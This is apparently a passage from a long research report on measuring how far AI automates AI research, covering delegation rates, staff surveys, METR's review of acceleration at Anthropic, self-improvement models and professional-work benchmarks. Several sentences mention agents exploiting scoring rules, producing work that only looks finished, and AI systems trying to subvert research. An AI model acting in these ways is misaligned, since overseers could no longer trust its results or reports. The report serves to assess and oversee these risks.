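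The 29% for environments is compatible with the company employee generating around a thousand of them with internal AI tools, because he was directing the work. An environment also needs a scoring rule that a model can't exploit, and AI can draft many environments without being able to tell which ones have a sound rule.

The spread also makes the rise since March harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. If they gave agents nine pieces of serving code to write for every training run to monitor, the agents would complete about 30% of the tasks at the rates in the table. If the researchers then assigned equal numbers of each, the agents would complete 52% without having improved. OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks may account for part of the rise. When it sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's task list, technical help and monitoring, the two tasks at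 the top of the table, were among the uses that had grown most noticeably between January and August.

The mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The lowest autumn rate in the table, for serving code, was slightly higher, so even if researchers had delegated only serving code in March, agents as good as the autumn ones should have completed more than 23%. This check is rough because the rates in the table may cover tasks of other lengths. OpenAI also found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the year, which would tend to lower success rates and hide some of the agents' improvement.

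### How short a task has to be for agents to be reliable

A researcher who wants to hand over a task and forget about it needs a success rate well above 46%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate the length of the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

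On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at the same success rate in early 2026. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, since a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Part of the gap also comes from different ways of measuring human time. METR times skilled programmers who may be new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. Four hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so a tenfold difference in speed could account for much of the gap. Naam argues that this no longer explains enough, because extrapolating the benchmark trend to newer models gives task lengths 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

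Naam's figures are good evidence against assuming that an agent with a four-hour benchmark score can reliably do half a day of a researcher's work, but they are a poorer guide to how useful the agents are. Usefulness also depends on how long it takes to check the work, which none of the success rates include. A researcher who can spot a failure in five minutes gains a lot by delegating three-hour tasks, even if the agent fails more than half of them, but she may lose time if checking takes two hours. OpenAI's warning about work that only looks finished suggests that checking can take a while.

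### Would you rather have an engineer?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on models with dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if it can fully automate AI research or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

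OpenAI asked its own researchers to make a very similar comparison. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. This bears directly on the High threshold, which is defined by a model's effect on researchers rather than by a benchmark score.

The result is also compatible with agents failing most long tasks, because a researcher can run a dozen agents overnight and keep whatever works, while a human engineer works during the day on one or two things at a time. But the poll measures preference, and people can prefer a tool that doesn't make them more productive. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Those tools were far weaker, but even 27 of 28 people can make the same mistake. All 28 also work at the company that built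 the model, so they aren't neutral.

A larger survey asked 101 members of the research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is well below the elevenfold growth in agents' running time. The estimate is also rough, because the choice was hypothetical and three months is too short for a team to notice the loss of people who understand its older code.

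Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions Anthropic's account of its own productivity gains and describes better measurement of uplift as hard but doable. The most direct approach would be a randomised trial like METR's, inside an AI company and on its real research tasks. Such a trial would be expensive, and many researchers would now object to working without agents, but a company could also compare new agents with last year's.

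### Measures that would tell outsiders more

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for the automation of AI R&D and recommend using them together, because some make up for the weaknesses of others. One metric is how researchers divide their time. If agents took over monitoring but researchers spent the freed hours checking the agents' work, a record of their time would show this, while an index based on automation levels might show only that AI leads in monitoring. The record would also show how much of the time saved goes into new research. Time-tracking software could collect this data, although some staff would find it intrusive.

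Another is capital's share of research spending:

capital share = spending on computing / (spending on computing + spending on people)

If AI replaces researchers' labour, a company should spend relatively more on chips and less on salaries. Accountants can calculate the share of spending that goes to chips without asking an AI to judge anything. But that share also rises when a company trains bigger models, so interpreting it would also require the number of researchers and a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power.

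Several of the proposed metrics concern control over the research. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, for example if agents make fewer errors than people or if AI tools are good at finding errors. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. To tell which is happening, a company could list what agents may do without permission, record how often AI makes or shapes high-stakes decisions, and check finished projects for errors its reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI's part in important decisions and the number of defects in its work rose at the same time, which neither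 the 26% nor the 46% would show.

They also want companies to compare how far AI automates safety research with how far it automates research that makes models more capable. The published figures show how much companies put into safety research, but not whether agents are as useful there as elsewhere. During one week in July, Anthropic devoted to safety about 6% of its AI R&D computing power, and about 12% of the computing power it used for AI-driven research. It calls both estimates conservative, and computing power is a poor measure of safety research that depends mostly on people's time. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through hiring and researchers changing teams.

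The companies also have a commercial interest in these numbers, because reporting more delegation helps them sell agents, although it may also attract regulators. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain from buying more AI, uses the 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of what agents can do.

Outside review has helped somewhat. METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated R&D and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. In November METR published another assessment of whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR on part of its argument, though METR doesn't sell the models.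 Naam criticises Anthropic for the redactions and considers OpenAI's published data much more detailed.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert the research, and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. Companies could then report figures they would never show a competitor. If governments published only totals, officials could still compare one company with another, but the public could not.

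These metrics all describe how the companies do their research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that the companies also share a measure of the result, which is how well each new model predicts text outside its training data. If agents took over more of the work but this measure improved no faster than before, the extra delegation would be saving people effort without speeding up this part of AI development.

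## Whether automated research makes AI improve faster

A company can hand half of its research tasks to AI without releasing better models any sooner. The speedup depends on whether AI agents take over the steps that were slowing the research down, and on how long the remaining steps take.

### Why ten times faster can mean 3.6 times faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Coding, launching experiments and monitoring them take 80 of those hours, and a researcher spends the other 20 deciding what to test and what the results mean. If agents do the 80 hours of work ten times faster, that part takes 8 hours, but the researcher still needs 20. The project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster.

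The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it applies to any process with several steps. Let the whole process take one unit of time, and let *f* be the share of that time spent on the part that speeds up. If that part becomes *s* times faster, it takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The speed-up of the whole, *S*, is the old time divided by the new:

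S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As *s* grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). In the example, the project can never run more than 5 times as fast, because the researcher's 20 hours are a fifth of the original total.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That part runs 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
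| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The law assumes that people keep doing the remaining work the same way, but they may not. Instead of spending a day deciding which of ten ideas to test, the researcher could have agents test all ten, which would cut some of her 20 hours too. The agents could also add to her hours, as happened with code review. If checking their output took her an extra 10 hours, the project would take 38 hours and run only 2.6 times faster.

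### Computing power as a second limit

Testing ten ideas takes about ten times as much computing power as testing one. Suppose an idea needs two days of a researcher's work, then five days of training on a cluster of chips. If AI agents make her part ten times faster, the idea takes 5.2 days instead of 7, so the whole process is only about 1.35 times as fast. She could prepare other experiments during those five days, but they would have to wait in a queue if the company had no free chips to run them.

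AI can ease this limit by reducing the computing time each experiment needs, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale for Gemini. An agent that finds a bug before a run starts saves the chip time the run would have wasted. Choosing better experiments would also help, but that requires research taste, which agents have so far mostly lacked.

Companies also buy more chips every year, but they did so before coding agents existed, so steady growth in computing power can't by itself explain faster progress. For this reason, METR would have been surprised to find a clear acceleration at Anthropic. Improvements get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on adding computing power, so some other input would have to grow a great deal to speed up overall progress.

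### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for such an acceleration at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

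thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. The list covers most of what an outsider would want, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, headcount, spending on agents, and staff surveys by team. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and put some topics off limits in the interviews.

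METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, so researchers can compare models from different years even when the older benchmarks have become too easy. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

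This figure compares two rates of improvement, so it doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) who redrew METR's chart puts the recent rate at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Anthropic's models therefore gained roughly as much in one year as they had in the previous two.

Part of METR's 1.9 figure comes from models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own document on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. According to thezvi, the document on Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's review, estimated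 at least 1.5. The rising estimates are consistent with a growing acceleration, but there are so few models that each new one can change the slope noticeably.

METR's overall conclusion is more cautious than its confidence interval. Most staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within the team.

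The conclusion also applies only to well-specified tasks, because a benchmark needs answers that someone can grade. METR is less sure how far work without a clear goal has sped up. The index can also understate progress. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, METR has observed that mathematics scores have not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

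### Where the 80% comes from

METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has doubled, then on a simple reading, Anthropic without AI would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

The 80% figure is a judgement based largely on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. 80,000 Hours says that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

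The published evidence that AI caused the faster improvement is weaker. The scores began to climb faster around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Several researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their area, and one described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Researchers also reported early signs of Claude doing significant research without them. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from people working with AI.

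The timing alone is weak evidence, because METR believes causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the slope changed. The argument from ruling out other causes is more persuasive, but it depends on internal data about hiring, efficiency and computing power, most of which readers cannot see.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and its redactions cover most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to say so and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. A reader with the full report might reach a figure well above or below 80%.

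Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded for the company, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the speed-up was hard to measure exactly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions because details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to hide a training method, but it is harder to apply to a total such as headcount. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and he has promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

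### Other reasons the line might be steeper

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large model could account for much of the change. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times, according to 80,000 Hours.

Others had noticed the jump long before METR's review. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* measured it on the public index when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. He warned that such an increase brings forward progress that would have come later, and that Anthropic could not keep repeating it.

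METR's finding about training compute only partly answers this. A company can add chips at a steady rate and still use an unusually large share of them for one model, which makes the recent slope look steeper if that model comes near the end of the period. When dprkay fitted a chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one, so the jump does not explain all of the increase. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has a different reply to Ord: METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but Ord cannot assess the redacted evidence.

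METR tried other ways of analysing the scores and got speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for this lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the later rise isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

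The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more specific explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024 OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. Around then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast, which nostalgebraist traces almost entirely to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began improving roughly twice as fast. Each company has sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's may be the same gain from reasoning models, a year later.

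This explanation fits the public data well. If coding agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI's heavy use of its own agents should have produced a second bend in OpenAI's line by now, but none is visible. OpenAI's unreleased models might show one, but Anthropic's bend was visible even without its unreleased models. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would also make the later rise look like catching up. However, METR also found evidence in interviews and internal data that AI was a continuing cause. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic did speed up, but there is little reason to expect the same cause to speed it up again.

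Naam, who doubts that benchmark progress carries over to real work, looks at the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time. Naam finds that this length grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict, and that the gap is widening.

Naam uses little Anthropic data, so he and METR are mostly describing different companies. They also measure different things, and a model can improve quickly on tasks with a clear answer while barely becoming more reliable on messy work. Not all of OpenAI's figures show slow growth, either. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents completed alone doubled between March and October. Naam's evidence is still a good reason not to conclude from METR's result that all of Claude's abilities are improving twice as fast as before.

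### Staff estimates of uplift

In March 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had sped up their own work by a factor of about four. According to a Redwood Research post, this would literally mean that Anthropic would do as well without AI if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour they now work, without tiring. The post described that as very unlikely.

By October, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

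Amdahl's law shows how much a speedup on some tasks can exceed the speedup of the whole job. If AI made the tasks that used to take 55% of a researcher's time 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, her work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. Asked how much AI speeds up her work, she might honestly answer "12" because she is thinking of the tasks she gives to Claude.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May for using a staff survey in its February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also objects that the risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it. METR's November findings describe a company where AI substantially speeds up research without automating all of it.

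In a survey published the same month, METR (2026) asked people about the value of their work as well as its speed. Respondents reported a median 3-fold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the question. If a researcher makes ten charts in the time she used to spend on one, but only two are useful, her speed has risen much more than the value of her work. Respondents estimated the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR doubted even these lower figures, partly because its own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

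Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, avoids surveys by starting from Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. In one common model, output is proportional to

code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where *a* is the share of time that coding used to take. If coding took half the time and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. A smaller share for coding gives a smaller gain.

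The calculation holds only if the extra code is worth as much as the old code, and Anthropic itself doubts that it is. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him and that no person besides him has checked the mathematics, though Claude has. A commenter on his post described a team that tests more product ideas because code is easier to produce, but finds good ones only about as often as before. Most of such a team's extra code goes into ideas it later drops.

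### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Whether the number is slightly above or below two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI abilities, includes a commitment tied to a threshold of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and this is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

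In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. The private version, which METR read, put the speedup closer to double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under a factor of two and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

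METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but readers could not have known from it that the company was within a few per cent of its own threshold on that indicator.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, a later filing reaches the same conclusion, citing the current pace and what Anthropic expects of its next models.

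Someone could still dispute this using METR's own numbers. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI's part of the acceleration is less than a doubling. The threshold requires only that the doubling be "plausibly" due to AI, so Anthropic had to interpret the rule as well as measure its progress. The result also depends on METR's baseline, which began in March 2024, because the current pace would be less than twice that of a faster earlier period.

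### When faster research keeps getting faster

A single doubling would bring the next few models sooner, but the effect would be much larger if those models then sped up the research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on whether this feedback could sustain itself.

A simple version of the problem starts from an equation that economists use for research in general:

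growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, meaning the ability a company's methods get from a given amount of computing power. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

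When people do the research, R grows only as fast as a company can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it, and R rises in proportion to A, because better software means more and better AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With illustrative values of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23%, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10 and the third about 8. With the values swapped, the second takes about 15 months and the third about 18. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating.

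Limited computing power makes the condition for accelerating progress harder to meet. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and on *K*, the chips available for experiments, so that R is proportional to A^½ × K^½. If K stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ/2 − β). With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent falls from +0.3 to −0.1, so software progress that would have sped up instead slows a little with each doubling of A. If every experiment needs a fixed number of chips, and AI labour can't substitute for them, extra AI researchers stop helping once the chips are fully used.

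A company can offset this by buying chips or by finding better algorithms that make each experiment need less computing power. In an analysis that Anthropic redacted, METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this because its view changed several times as it learned more.

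METR's doubling doesn't show that λ is greater than β. Giving researchers better tools raises R once, which lifts the growth rate even when β is greater than λ. The gain then fades as improvements get harder to find. Feedback strong enough to sustain itself would make the growth rate keep rising with each generation of models. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it lists them among the reasons its estimate could be too low, but the faster trend is only about a year old.

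Some forecasters have nevertheless changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that, because of METR's review, he thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is much more likely within one to two years. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

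Anthropic's scores over the next year will be a better test of whether each generation of models speeds up work on the next than the past year's scores were. Suppose the company's computing power keeps growing as before. If its models gain about 29 points on the index again, research will still be faster than it was in 2024 but will have stopped accelerating. A gain of 40 or 50 points would be much stronger evidence that the models are speeding up the work.

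## How AI performs on the work of other occupations

METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. Much professional work is harder to grade, because a test suite can't check an architect's drawings or a lawyer's advice. Since autumn 2025, several groups have therefore built tests from professional work, often with professionals grading the results. The same model can look close to an expert on one test and nearly useless on another.

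### GDPval compares single pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer. Contributors included lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers.

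These professionals, who had 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product the professional made in response. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. To grade a model, another professional in the same occupation reads the request and ranks the unlabelled human and model results, so the human baseline is one experienced person's attempt. Graders could sometimes guess which result came from a model because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

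On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. That score dates from the benchmark's launch in 2025, and today's models should do better. The scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, released 15 months later. At that pace, they would have passed 50% in early 2026.

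A result that loses to an expert's may still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing results, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the reviewers judged the model's result better than the expert's, and in most of the rest they judged it acceptable but weaker. Overall, 61% of GPT-5's results lost. If 29% of those were unusable, about four in five of all its results were good enough to use.

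The expert has to read a result to know whether it is one of the good ones. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time this leaves her to save. Suppose she tries the model once, reviews what it produces, and does the task herself if the result falls short. The average task then takes

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is her reviewing time, *H* is the time the task takes by hand, and *w* is the share of results that match or beat an expert's. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average and doing the task by hand took 404. GPT-5 finished in under five minutes, about 90 times as fast as a person. But with *w* at 39%, the whole process takes about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

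Raising *w* to 80% would make her about twice as fast. Even a model that never lost would make her only about 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes on each review. Amdahl's law applies again here, since reviewing doesn't speed up. The estimate somewhat understates the model's benefit, because a manager would also review a human's work, and an expert who requires only usable results would redo fewer of them.

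The requests in GDPval also contain most of the information needed to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, and struggled most with working out the missing context.

### Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The 240 projects they kept include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

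An agent receives the client's brief and input files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders. Most of the AI work had obvious faults, so judging it was probably easier than choosing between two competent reports.

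When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and others drew the same house differently in each view. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

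Scores have since risen quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.17%. Evaluators graded Fable 5 on only 218 of the projects, so its rate would be 14.6% if it failed all the others. People still do the grading because AI judges gave scores that were far too high.

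The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents these results as a substantial improvement over earlier models, which is fair, since the best rate rose more than sixfold in eight months. But in July the best agent still failed about five projects in six. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best rate may now be higher than 16.1%.

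### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

When the tests launched, GPT-5 matched or beat the expert on 39.0% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The table shows how each test might use an invented example of a bakery that wants a new kitchen layout.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A detailed request, a measured drawing of the kitchen and a list of equipment | The client's brief and a sketch |
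| What it has to produce | A layout on one page, with a short explanation | A floor plan, a 3D model and pictures of the kitchen from several angles |
| What the test leaves out | Talking to the bakers and working out what they need | Meeting the client, working in a team and revising after feedback |
| What counts as success | An industrial engineer, comparing blind, rates it as good as or better than an expert's | Evaluators find that it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's version and that a reasonable client would accept it |

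The two tests differ mainly in the work they contain. An AI can write a good one-page explanation without being able to build a 3D model, and on the Remote Labor Index the pictures also have to match the floor plan. Projects on that index have more parts than GDPval tasks and usually take longer, so an agent has more ways to fail. Stricter grading explains little of the gap. If OpenAI had counted every usable result as a success, GPT-5's score would have been about 80%, even further from 1.7%.

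The choice of projects widened the gap further. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and most legal work to protect personal information. Those decisions make sense for a test meant to track improvement, but they lower its estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. Leaving out tutoring, project management and other work with people probably raises that estimate.

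Some of the early failures may also have come from the set-up. The average attempt cost $2.34, and GPT-5 did better typing commands (1.7%) than operating a desktop with a mouse (0.8%). On GDPval, OpenAI found that telling GPT-5 to check the formatting of every file before submitting it raised its win rate by five percentage points.

The GDPval score would be the better guide for the bakery's owner if she already had measurements and wanted a document she could check. The Remote Labor Index would be better if she wanted to hand over a sketch and get back everything a builder needs. Neither score is an estimate of how much digital work AI can do, because neither test is a random sample of that work.

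### Long tasks in law, banking and consulting

A model can also fail because it has to find the relevant information itself. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the kind of work done by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The researchers work for Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train and test AI. Teams of professionals played roles such as partner and analyst for five to ten days, and produced the emails, spreadsheets and slides of a realistic project. The 33 projects, which Mercor calls "worlds", contain an average of 166 files each.

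The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can solve only by using those files. If the bakery were a chain preparing to expand, an agent might have to calculate how soon a new kitchen would pay for itself, using the rent from one file and the sales forecast from another. Most tasks end in a short written answer, and only 58 require the agent to create or edit a file.

Each task has between one and ten criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each criterion. It also came first in the test, which could cast doubt on its grading, but Vidgen and colleagues found that its grades matched those of human experts 98.5% of the time. For a human baseline, experts who had not written the tasks attempted 96 of them from scratch, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task. This confirmed that people could do the tasks, but it didn't measure how often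 they would meet every criterion.

At the benchmark's launch in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. Each agent tried every task eight times to show how consistent it was. If every attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, Gemini would have passed 89% of tasks at least once and almost none all eight times. It actually passed 36.7% at least once and 13.4% all eight times. It could therefore do about one in eight tasks reliably, but it failed nearly two thirds of them on every attempt.

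The 13.4% would be more useful to an employer who knew in advance which tasks it included. Otherwise, someone has to check every answer, because a wrong valuation can look as tidy as a right one.

The models in that comparison date from 2025 or, at the latest, early January 2026, so 24.0% is a poor guide to how current agents perform. Mercor's public leaderboard has newer scores, but they aren't directly comparable with those from studies that use other settings. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which compares ways of giving agents access to software, notes that the leaderboard uses each model's maximum reasoning effort and a newer version of the software.

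### Completing a task and earning partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests whether agents can use a computer as an office worker does. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding the receipts in an email account, checking them against a bank statement and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

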